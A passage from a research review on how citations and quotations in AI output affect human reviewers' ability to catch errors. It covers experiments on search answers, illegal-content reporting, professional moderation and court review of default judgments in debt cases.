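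Ding and colleagues expected doubt to lead to checking. They drew on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea of trust as "anti-monitoring", that trusting someone partly means not watching over them. Participants who hovered did give lower ratings, as this theory predicts, but the experiment can't show whether doubt led them to check or what they saw led them to lower their ratings. It also can't show how often participants caught errors, because they asked whatever they liked and the researchers did not score the answers as right or wrong.

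### Incorrect and invented links in AI search

Li and Aral (2025) tested false links directly in *Human Trust in AI Search*, a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Reference links raised participants' trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or hallucinated. A hallucinated link is a fabricated citation that can look as good as a real one until someone opens it.

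This study is better evidence that bad citations can raise trust than Ding and colleagues' experiment, because the comparison was planned and the sample was broader. But it also measures trust instead of error detection. A search result can be correct even if its link is false, so someone who trusts it slightly more because of the link has been misled about the evidence but hasn't necessarily accepted a wrong answer.

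The effect on trust may also be fragile. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 5,151 people to see a chatbot's answer with either no indicator of reliability or one of several, including sources and various statements of the model's confidence. The answer was either correct or incorrect, and the question was about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence and source indicators had small effects on how participants first perceived the chatbot, but these disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

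That is encouraging where people soon find out about mistakes. But if an employee refuses a refund based on a misread clause and the customer gives up, the employee may never learn of the mistake and may keep relying on their first impression.

### Real sources attached to wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured participants' decisions as well as their impressions. In a preregistered experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system.

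The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, on randomly assigned questions. The researchers took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found them all to be real and relevant. The sources tended to give accurate information even when Theta's answer was wrong. Most citations for wrong answers were therefore misgrounded, and a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer.

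When Theta gave no explanation, sources reduced agreement with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with its right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%, although the increase was not significant by itself. The difference between the two effects was significant (*p* = 0.002), which is good evidence that real sources helped people tell wrong answers from right ones.

Explanations made people agree more in both cases. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Because each question had only two possible answers, disagreeing with Theta meant rejecting its answer, so Kim and colleagues' results can also be expressed as rejection rates:

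| Shown with Theta's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

The last column shows sensitivity, calculated from the two rejection rates with the signal detection formula in the first section. Sensitivity is negative in the first two rows because participants without sources rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Sources raised sensitivity to slightly above zero, which is still close to guessing.

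The last row most resembles the AI outputs that reviewers usually see, which both cite something and explain why it matters. Participants rejected 23.1% of wrong answers that had both sources and an explanation, barely more than the 21.8% they rejected when Theta gave only an answer. The sources roughly offset the harm done by the explanation. Sources may also help less when there is an explanation. They raised rejections of wrong answers by 5.9 percentage points with an explanation and by 10.0 points without one, but Kim and colleagues found no significant three-way interaction, so this difference could be due to chance.

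Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants answered correctly in 30.3% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was wrong but consistent. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Even with a contradictory explanation, participants accepted the wrong answer in about seven in ten cases.

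### The detection model applied to wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also recorded who clicked on the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any, 74 clicked in some of the four tasks that had sources, and 45 clicked in all four.

These records make it possible to fill in the detection model from the first section. Participants saw a wrong answer with sources 616 times and clicked in 154 of those cases, so the checking rate *c* is 25%. When they clicked, they were right 37.0% of the time (*d*), and when they didn't, they were right 24.2% of the time (*b*). The overall detection rate with sources is therefore

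0.25 × 37.0% + 0.75 × 24.2% = 27.4%

Without sources, participants were right about 19.5% of the wrong answers (*u*). All of these figures combine responses with and without explanations.

The overall gain of 7.9 points is a causal estimate, because the researchers randomly chose which answers came with sources. In the model, 3.2 points of the gain come from the higher accuracy of people who clicked, and 4.7 points come from *b* being higher than *u*. Taken at face value, this split would mean that sources helped mainly people who never opened them. The break-even checking rate would be negative, so sources would have improved detection even if nobody had clicked.

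But the researchers did not decide at random who clicked. Participants who clicked may have been more careful or less sure of the answer, so their accuracy might have differed even without sources. The averages are consistent with very different effects of clicking:

| | Clicked | Did not click |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with sources (observed) | 37.0% | 24.2% |
| Correct without sources, if clickers are careful people (invented) | 30.0% | 16.0% |
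| Correct without sources, if unopened links have no effect (calculated) | 5.4% | 24.2% |

Both lower rows average out to the 19.5% accuracy observed without sources. In the middle row, clickers would have done fairly well even without sources, so opening one raises their accuracy by only 7 points, while the mere presence of links somehow raises everyone else's by about 8. In the bottom row, people click in just the cases where they would otherwise have been fooled, and opening a source raises their accuracy by nearly 32 points. We can't tell from comparing 37.0% with 24.2% which row is closer to the truth.

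The same arithmetic does limit how much harm unopened sources could have done. If the clickers would have caught no errors without sources, the others would have caught 26.0%, since three-quarters of 26.0% is 19.5%. With sources they caught 24.2%, so in this experiment sources reduced their detection rate by at most 1.8 points, leaving sampling error aside.

That result is less reassuring because Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the internet. Without sources, participants could only think about the question and guess, which probably kept *u* low. That restriction also means the experiment can't show whether seeing a citation stops people from looking elsewhere. In the refund example, the fair comparison is with an employee who sees no clause number and can search the whole policy.

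The detection rate after clicking was also surprisingly low, at 37.0%, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants who clicked may not have read the page or found the relevant line. They spent an average of 2.11 minutes on tasks in which they clicked, counting both correct and wrong answers, and this included the time to read the question and rate the response.

### How often people check

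How often people check sources varies widely between studies. Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some search results. In an analysis of ordinary browsing, *Investigating Click Behaviors on Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was an AI Overview, compared with 15% when there wasn't. A Pew Research Center summary, based on browsing data that 900 US adults agreed to share, also describes clicks on the cited sources as very rare.

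Many of those searches were surely trivial, and nobody had asked the users to verify anything. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Hovering and clicking rates both stayed below 25% for every chatbot, and hovering was always more common. Twelve students are too few for precise estimates, but the instruction to judge accuracy wasn't enough to make them open most of the references.

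| Setting | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, ChatGPT only | Hovering over a reference | about 22% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, ChatGPT only | Clicking a reference | about 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Clicking at least one source | 25.8% |
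| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Clicking at least one source | 63.8% |

The highest rate comes from a preliminary study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while explaining their thoughts to a researcher on a video call. The participants had often asked for the sources themselves, following examples from the researchers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud can change how people behave. Reviewers may similarly check more often when a supervisor is watching, so the rate measured during a supervised trial could be much higher than the rate a month later.

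People's own accounts suggest more checking than the Google data do. In a survey of 1,000 US users of AI by Warren and colleagues, most said they verify chatbot answers at least some of the time. Both findings can be true, because someone who verifies one answer in fifty does sometimes verify answers. People can also verify an answer without opening its citations. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment with six questions in which 82 participants consulted outside sources for every question and 63 for none. Most often, though, participants opened none of the links that the chatbot supplied.

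In the detection model, a checking rate of 50% could mean that every reviewer opens half of the citations, or that half of the reviewers open all of them. In the second case, an error's chance of being caught depends heavily on which reviewer receives it, which the average detection rate does not show.

It also matters which answers people check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong (28.2% and 27.9% without an explanation), so they evidently couldn't tell which answers needed checking. With one of the uncertainty displays tested in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants clicked links on 20.4% of wrong answers and 11.8% of correct ones. Without a display, the rates didn't differ significantly. A display can therefore direct checking toward errors, at least to some extent, without everyone having to check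 more.

At the lowest of these rates, opening citations hardly affects detection. If only 1% of people had clicked in Kim and colleagues' experiment and the other figures had stayed the same, the clickers' higher accuracy would have added about 0.13 points to the overall detection rate. The effect of citations would then depend almost entirely on how they influence people who don't open them.

### Why ratings and decisions can move in opposite directions

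The experiments on trust suggest that citations make bad answers look better, while Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests they help people reject bad answers. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing people's ratings with their decisions, and Kim and colleagues recorded both.

When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised participants' average rating of how well it justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale. Participants' average confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43. Yet their agreement with the wrong answers fell by ten percentage points. From the ratings alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that sources make over-reliance worse.

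This result is possible because the average combines people who behaved differently. Many participants saw the links and thought more highly of the response without opening them. Others opened a link, found that it contradicted Theta and changed their answer. In comments afterwards, 45 participants wrote that they had not followed Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. For wrong answers with sources, participants who had clicked a link rated the justification at 4.08, compared with 4.87 among those who had not, though those who clicked may have been more critical from the start.

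*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links individual claims in an AI answer about research papers to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with a standard one (*p* = 0.015), but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly (*p* = 0.313). With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

### What a reader finds at the other end of the link

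The experiments also differ in what readers could learn by checking the sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the cited pages generally contained the correct answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, a random citation led to a page about some other question, and in Li and Aral's, a hallucinated link did not lead to a useful page. Readers can use a page that contradicts an answer to correct it, but an irrelevant page or a broken link shows them only that the evidence is missing, and they still have to find out whether the answer is true.

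Finding a bad source can make people more careful. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study said they became less confident when links failed to open or didn't contain relevant information. But Kim and colleagues warn that their favourable result depends on accurate and relevant sources, and that junk sources might make a response look more trustworthy without giving people any way to correct it. Together, the two lines of research suggest that people trust an answer more when it has citations, even bad ones they haven't opened, and that opening citations helps them correct errors mainly when the sources are good.

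People don't have to open a source if the evidence is already on the screen. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants saw web search results alongside AI-generated text. One group saw a fixed set of results, and another ran their own searches. Both groups rated hallucinated content as less accurate than a group without search results did, but only those who ran their own searches also rated genuine content as more accurate.

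This comparison is relevant to the design of review software because a citation, like a fixed set of results, shows the reader what someone else has chosen. Running a search resembles looking through the whole refund policy, which is how an employee might find the omitted exception. However, the participants rated accuracy and did not have to approve or reject anything.

### From members of the public to trained reviewers

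Most people in these experiments knew little about the questions they were asked. Kim and colleagues chose such participants deliberately, and they note that their findings may not apply to people who know enough to engage more deeply with an answer. A trained reviewer, such as an employee who handles refunds every day, may remember that defective goods have their own clause and reject the kettle decision without opening any source. In the model, this experience would raise *b*, *d* and *u* together, so it is hard to predict whether citations would help experts more or less than they help the public.

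The best available comparison is Chanda and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section. When physicians were right at first and the AI system was wrong, they kept their answer about 65% of the time after examining its sources. Kim and colleagues' participants were right in 37.0% of the cases where they opened a source for the chatbot's wrong answer. Expertise may explain part of the gap, but the physicians had also committed to an answer beforehand, had to judge every source, and were counted only if their first answer was correct. No study has yet given experts and members of the public the same task with the same citations.

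Working conditions could easily cancel out the benefits of training. Theta was wrong half the time, but a deployed system will usually be right far more often, so its reviewers may get into the habit of not opening citations. Kim and colleagues' participants had little opportunity to develop this habit because they answered only eight questions and received no feedback. Ding and colleagues looked for a decline in checking over ten questions and found none, but ten questions are very few compared with a reviewer's normal workload.

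Some people may take a citation to mean that the answer has already been checked. One of the eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed said of a high-confidence label, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". We don't know how many people read citations the same way, but a precise clause number could plausibly give a similar impression, particularly in an organization where staff assume that the legal department has approved the software.

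These experiments differ most from rule citations when an answer is wrong but its source seems to support it. Kim and colleagues asked questions whose answers a reader could look up, such as the population of Brazil. In the kettle case, opening clause 4.3 only confirms the rule the assistant cited, so checking the citation could make a careful employee more confident in the mistake.

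## People shown the law or policy that a post is said to break

Someone who reports a post as illegal can read the law and still be unsure whether the post breaks it. Two experiments have tested this kind of judgment. In one, members of the public chose which provision of German law a post violated. In the other, professional moderators decided whether posts broke their platform's rules, sometimes with the relevant rule on the screen.

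### Reporting posts under the Digital Services Act

Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. Facebook's form for Germany asks users to choose from 22 provisions, nearly all from the German Criminal Code, or "Something else". Few people know how "breach of the public peace" differs from "public incitement to crime", so an AI assistant that suggests the provision could be useful.

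Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested such assistants in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, using a mock social network with a reporting form modelled on Facebook's. They recruited 489 people in Germany and kept 450, excluding those who had technical problems or reported harmless posts. Each participant saw twelve posts, including two illegal ones from the same category: banned symbols, public incitement to crime, incitement to hatred, or illegal drug sales. Participants chose a provision, wrote their reasons and recommended an action, such as removing the post. They could earn a bonus for choosing the correct provision and giving good reasons.

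The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to each of three groups. For the first group, an AI assistant highlighted one provision and gave a short rationale. For the second, it highlighted nothing and gave arguments for and against several provisions, following computer scientist Tim Miller's proposal that AI systems should present evidence on competing options instead of recommending one. The third group had no AI help. In both AI groups, the assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

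### A wrong provision that almost fits

One of the posts calls foreigners parasites and says they should be driven out. The correct provision is section 130, incitement to hatred, but one of the planned errors cited section 111, public incitement to crime.

Section 111 is a real provision that covers people who publicly call for crimes, so a participant who looked it up would find nothing wrong with the citation itself. The phrase "driven out" even sounds a little like such a call. To catch the error, the participant would have to compare the post with both provisions and see that section 130 fits better. The equivalent in the refund example is citing a genuine clause that doesn't cover the purchase.

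In the first design, a participant would see section 111 already highlighted next to a reason for choosing it, while in the second they would see arguments on both sides and have to choose. The second design didn't reveal the correct answer. The researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than the others, many of which had only weak or placeholder text.

Sekwenz and colleagues planted three types of error:

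| Planted error | What the assistant favoured | Example for the post about foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | A similar provision that doesn't fit | Section 111, public incitement to crime |
| Overbroad | A related provision that stretches the law too far | Section 166, defamation of religions |
| Out-of-scope | An irrelevant provision | Section 201a, violation of privacy by taking images |

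### Accuracy when the assistant was right and wrong

Participants did much better with competing arguments when the assistant was wrong:

| | One provision highlighted | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision chosen, assistant wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision chosen, assistant right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time, assistant right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

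The 28-point difference in the first row is too large to put down to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the group sizes, runs from about 17 to 39 points. The 46.0% is a conservative measure of error detection, because participants who rejected the assistant's provision but then chose another wrong one still counted as incorrect.

When the assistant was right, the group with competing arguments did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two designs may still not be equally good, because Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether accuracy was the same to within five percentage points and couldn't establish that it was. The evidence that competing arguments take longer is also fairly weak. The time difference was barely significant in one test (*p* = 0.0498, one-tailed) and just short of significance in another (*p* = 0.064).

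The signal detection measure from the first section can show whether the second group was simply more inclined to go against the assistant. Counting a correct choice of provision when the assistant was wrong as a hit, and a wrong choice when the assistant was right as a false alarm, gives a sensitivity of about 1.0 with one provision and 1.6 with competing arguments. So participants with competing arguments were also better at telling good AI output from bad.

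### Why near-misses did the most harm

Sekwenz and colleagues report that near-misses reduced accuracy the most and out-of-scope errors the least. One can estimate the accuracy for each type of error from their odds ratios and overall totals, but these estimates omit the model's adjustment for legal category, and each is based on only 44 to 54 people.

| Planted error | One provision highlighted | Arguments for and against |
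|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | about 23% | about 76% |
| Overbroad | about 44% | about 78% |
| Out-of-scope | about 75% | about 70% |

People probably checked whether the highlighted provision sounded right without comparing it closely with the alternatives. A quick look is enough to see that a provision about taking private images does not apply to a written insult to foreigners, but it is not enough to rule out Section 111. A wrong citation therefore seems more dangerous when the rule is plausible, and a competent language model is more likely to cite a plausible wrong rule than an absurd one.

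The true effect of a plausible error could be even larger, because some of the planned near-misses weren't very plausible. For example, one near-miss for posts offering drugs for sale was forgery of data.

Competing arguments helped most with near-misses and apparently not at all with out-of-scope errors. Sekwenz and colleagues write that they helped with every type of error, but their own model doesn't support this. In that model, the odds of choosing the correct provision were about eleven times higher with competing arguments for near-misses, but slightly lower for out-of-scope errors. A separate analysis of how far participants' answers were from the correct provision also shows essentially no advantage for out-of-scope errors. Across all error types combined, the percentages imply odds about 3.3 times higher with competing arguments.

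### How often the assistant would have to be wrong

The assistant was wrong half the time, which favours the design that copes better with errors. A platform would want to know what happens with a more reliable assistant. If *e* is the share of posts on which the assistant is wrong, the results imply an overall accuracy of

86.7% − 40.7*e* with one highlighted provision

82.0% − 8.0*e* with competing arguments

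where 40.7 and 8.0 are the percentage points that each group lost when the assistant was wrong. The two are equal when *e* is about 14%. If the assistant were wrong 5% of the time, the highlighted provision would give slightly better results overall (84.7% against 81.6%). If it were wrong 30% of the time, competing arguments would be ahead by about five points.

This threshold is rough because it depends on the 4.7-point difference when the assistant was right, which could be due to chance. If the true difference is zero, competing arguments are better at any error rate. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a more reliable assistant the same way and that its mistakes would have the same mix of types.

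Error rates above 14% are realistic in moderation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models' judgments of posts from the social network Bluesky with those of human annotators. Among randomly chosen posts, the annotators considered 45% of those flagged as harmful by Gemini 3.5 to be safe, and 69% of those flagged by GPT-5.6. Harmful posts were rare in this sample, so these percentages rest on few cases. Among posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, only 12% to 13% of the models' flags were wrong. These errors were about whether a post broke any rule, whereas Sekwenz and colleagues planted errors about which rule it broke, so the comparison is loose.

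### What the missing comparison would show

Accuracy differed by 41 points depending on whether the assistant was right or wrong in the group with a highlighted provision, but by 8 points in the group with competing arguments. The second group may have weighed the arguments and rejected the bad ones. Or they may have paid little attention to the arguments and chosen from the list much as they would have alone.

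The unaided group's accuracy would help separate these explanations, but neither the paper nor its appendices report it. The results include this group only in a comparison of participants' written reasons. If unaided participants had chosen the correct provision 78% of the time, competing arguments would have made hardly any difference, and the main lesson would be that highlighting a wrong provision greatly reduces accuracy. If they had chosen it 60% of the time, competing arguments would have helped even when the best ones supported the wrong provision. The missing figure is *u* in the detection model, and without it we can't say whether either design helped people catch errors compared with having no AI.

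The two AI designs also differed in several ways. One preselected an answer, covered a single provision and gave only reasons in its favour, while the other left the choice open, covered several provisions and included reasons against them. Removing the preselected answer might have produced most of the benefit by itself, and would take much less work than generating arguments about every provision.

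Other experiments on Miller's proposal have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people shown evidence for and against several options were more accurate and less over-reliant on the AI than people shown a recommendation with an explanation. They also rejected correct AI output slightly more often, which fits the small loss in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants engaged little with the evidence. Competing arguments can only help people who read them. Sekwenz and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus and typically took more than three minutes per decision, but an unpaid user reporting a post from a phone might not read as much.

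The experiment's most important limit for the question of rule citations is that all three groups saw the same list of candidate provisions, so it tests how to present a provision, not whether to cite one. Sekwenz and colleagues' participants also had to choose the provision itself, whereas a rule citation usually supports some other decision, such as refusing a refund. An employee could agree with the refusal without paying attention to the clause, so the participants probably thought harder about the rule than many reviewers would.

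### Better choices without better reasons

A report under Article 16 must include an explanation as well as a legal provision. Two trained raters scored the participants' written reasons from 1 to 5 on coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, depth of reasoning, and overall quality. No score differed reliably between the three groups.

On all four scales, unaided participants scored slightly lower than those shown a highlighted provision, by 0.05 to 0.15 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. These results don't support the abstract's claim that highlighting one provision "can degrade" people's reasons compared with unaided reporting. The form may have evened out the scores, because it made everyone mark legal elements and supply evidence from the post.

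When the assistant was wrong, participants with a highlighted provision chose the wrong law more than half the time, yet the quality of the reasons also didn't fall reliably. People seem able to write a respectable justification for the wrong provision, so a well-written explanation gives whoever reads the report at the platform only weak evidence that the reporter has chosen the right law.

Competing arguments didn't make the recommended actions milder either. After overbroad errors, 91.7% of participants shown competing arguments recommended a severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 81.5% of those shown one highlighted provision. The difference could easily be due to chance. Sekwenz and colleagues call these severe recommendations "over-removal", but the posts were illegal, so removing them was arguably correct.

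They also measured how often people misrouted a report after an out-of-scope error. Almost everyone was counted as having done so, including the many who had chosen the correct provision, so we can't learn anything about the two designs from this measure.

### Professional moderators who know the rules

An earlier experiment comes closer to comparing a rule citation with none. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge whether posts broke the platform's policy. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts in three sets of 800. In one set they saw only the post. In another they also saw a description of the rule it was supposed to violate. In the third they saw the offending words tagged and linked to parts of the rule. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target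 and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

The description of the rule is much like a rule citation with the text attached. The tags also show how the rule applies to the post, which a citation leaves the reviewer to work out. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and rotated the sets of posts among them, so differences between posts can't explain the results.

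| | Rule description | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators who said they used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Moderators who said they used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Moderators who said they ignored it | 12% | 8% |

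The tags cut the average time per post, 18.14 seconds, by about 7.4%, while the rule description made no measurable difference. This is what one would expect from moderators who know the policy well, since they don't need to reread the rule but can save time if someone points out the relevant words. All the moderators who slowed down with the tags had started with them, so getting used to unfamiliar posts may explain some of the delay.

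Neither display changed accuracy significantly. When moderators saw only the post, their individual accuracy ranged from 73.13% to 92.13%, measured against labels from an existing dataset. Crowdworkers had assigned those labels, so some of the moderators' apparent mistakes may have been correct decisions.

### What happened when the cited rule was wrong

Calabrese and colleagues took their explanations from the dataset, because the best software then available for producing such tags was too unreliable, and altered some of them to simulate mistakes. In the conditions with explanations, 80 posts in each set of 800 did not violate the policy but came with an explanation of why they supposedly did. Another 80 violated the policy but came with a wrong explanation.

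One of the harmless posts repeats an insult about women and then tells the person who said it to shut up. The correct tags mark "shut up" as a rejection of the insult. The altered tags leave this out, so the post looks like an attack on women. The kettle decision similarly left out an exception, but here the missing words were in a short post that the moderator had in front of them.

Moderators' accuracy on the harmless posts did not change significantly when they saw a rule each post had supposedly broken. This is the most direct comparison so far between a wrong rule citation and no citation, and it shows no sign of automation bias. In the model's terms, *b* was about the same as *u*.

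The result is reassuring only about moderators like these, none of whom was new. Most said they looked at the rule description only when in doubt, so the rest of the time it could neither mislead nor help them. Calabrese and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with crowdworkers in which wrong explanations seemed able to change people's minds about whether a post was hateful. Professionals may be more resistant because they already know the policy. With 25 moderators and 80 harmless posts per condition, the moderator experiment could also have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

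We can learn less from the posts that broke the policy but had wrong explanations. Calabrese and colleagues told moderators to judge the post, not whether the explanation was correct, so a moderator who believed a wrong explanation and answered "violation" still got the answer right. The altered explanations also may not have changed the rule that moderators saw. In one published example, the altered tags name a different target group but keep the same kind of attack, so the rule's description could have stayed the same. Some moderators did complain about inaccurate tags after the experiment, so they had noticed at least some of the errors.

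Moderators' work has also changed since then. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which a platform gives a language model its written policy and the model returns a decision with an explanation. People now mostly review edge cases and appeals, or label training data. In Calabrese and colleagues' experiment, nine in ten posts violated the policy, whereas edge cases probably include more posts that almost break a rule but don't. Moderators are also most likely to be in doubt about edge cases, and so to read the rule the AI system cites.

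### Highlighted passages in a live review queue

Google tried a related form of help on real cases. In a pilot described in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a language model highlighted passages that might violate a policy before a human rater decided. Precision (the share of flagged content that was harmful) and recall (the share of harmful content that raters found) both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

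That is a larger gain in accuracy than Calabrese and colleagues observed, but the evidence for it is weaker. The pilot compared volunteer raters' results before and after the change, so other differences could account for part of the improvement. The highlighted passages also resembled Calabrese and colleagues' tags more than their rule descriptions. Thomas and colleagues warn that such help could bias raters towards agreeing with the model, and a rise in average accuracy doesn't rule this out. Raters could be finding more harmful content overall while following the model more often when it is wrong, much as in Skitka's experiment.

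### AI models that cite the rule matching their verdict

A moderator who reads the cited rule may find that it fits the AI system's verdict even when the verdict is wrong. Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules, gave it to several AI models, and asked them to support their decisions with excerpts from it. The rules that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited were more alike when the two models reached the same decision (a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule) than when they disagreed (0.58). Other pairs of models showed the same pattern.

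The disagreements about rude posts are especially relevant to the problem of citations that leave out exceptions. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 cited the exceptions. Each model cited a real rule that supported its answer.

Majumdar and colleagues did not test how people respond to these citations. But a reviewer who saw only Gemma 4's output would read the definition of rudeness without learning that an exception might apply. To find the exception, the reviewer would have to search the policy, which is about 3,000 words long at Bluesky and more than 26,000 at Meta. Moderators who spend 18 seconds on a post can't do that each time, so they would have to know the exception already or get it from a second model that disagreed with the first.

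## Law students reviewing default judgments with quotations from the file

Moderators often have to decide whether a rule covers a post. Court staff reviewing debt claims more often know the rule but have to find a date or an amount in a long file. A quotation can show them that detail in seconds, so citations have an unusually good chance of helping. Researchers at Stanford tested this with law students, and their experiment is the strongest evidence so far that AI recommendations with citations can improve a review.

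### Judgments that nobody contests

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff, made without a trial because the defendant didn't respond to the lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) notes that many defendants in eviction, debt and foreclosure cases never appear, and that the resulting judgments can be unjust. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that fewer than 9% of defendants in California debt collection cases respond. When no defendant is there to point out that a claim is too old or too large, the court's own review may be the only check.

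The Stanford researchers studied claims by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. California's Fair Debt Buying Practices Act, in force since 2014 according to the Judicial Council of California, requires these companies to file specific evidence. If a debt buyer has not complied, the court "shall not enter a default judgment", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. They spend about four minutes on each file, which averages about 55 pages.

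Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. They found 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late or missing evidence. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors the debt buyer should have corrected first. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. A defect doesn't mean the defendant owed nothing. But the court seems to have caught very few defects. Among 92 randomly sampled requests, it rejected none on the audited grounds, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

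### From the statute to a quotation

One requirement concerns the age of the debt. Under Public.law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 337*, a creditor generally has four years to sue on a written contract or account, and may not sue to collect the debt after that. The debt buyer therefore has to give a relevant date and support it with business records, authenticated by a sworn declaration. The checklist in the study turned this into three questions:

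- Does the complaint state the date of the last payment?
- Do the records with the sworn declaration confirm that date?
- Did the debt buyer file the complaint within four years of it?

If the answer to any of them is no, the case fails the requirement.

The researchers' Default Assistant answers such questions in four steps:

1. Software converts the file to text and retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant to the question.
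2. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts quotations and tables from those pages.
3. The software searches the original file for each extract, replaces it with the exact text found there, and discards any extract it can't find.
4. The model receives the remaining extracts and writes a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites them.

In one example, the assistant recommends "Satisfied" for the first question and quotes a sentence on page 2 of the complaint that gives the last payment date as 4 December 2022. The first question asks only what the complaint states, so a reviewer can answer it by checking that page. The second question can't be answered from the quotation, because the complaint is the debt buyer's own account of the facts. If the records confirm the date, the debt buyer has until December 2026 to sue. If they show a last payment in June 2019,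 a complaint filed in 2024 is too late, even though the assistant quoted it accurately.

Because the software checks the extracts before the model writes its recommendation, an invented quotation is very unlikely to reach the reviewer. The assistant can still misread a real quotation or fail to retrieve a relevant page. When it finds too little evidence, it recommends "Not Satisfied", so a missed page will often produce a needless warning. But if the missed page contradicts the complaint, the assistant could wrongly approve the claim.

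### Higher accuracy in less time

Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, using material they had designed with a court attorney who specializes in default judgments. The students then had up to ten minutes to review each case. All of them had the case files, the checklist and printed reference materials, but only one of two groups, chosen at random, saw the assistant's recommendations and quotations. In the revised analysis, the researchers compared 204 reviews from each group with answers based on the majority view of three annotators.

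Students with the assistant were correct about 94% of the time on the average requirement, compared with 88% for students without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. They were also 25.9% faster, taking roughly 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Their confidence was only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant.

| Requirement | Accuracy of students alone | Accuracy of students with the assistant | Accuracy of the assistant alone | Time saved |
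|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and four-year limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
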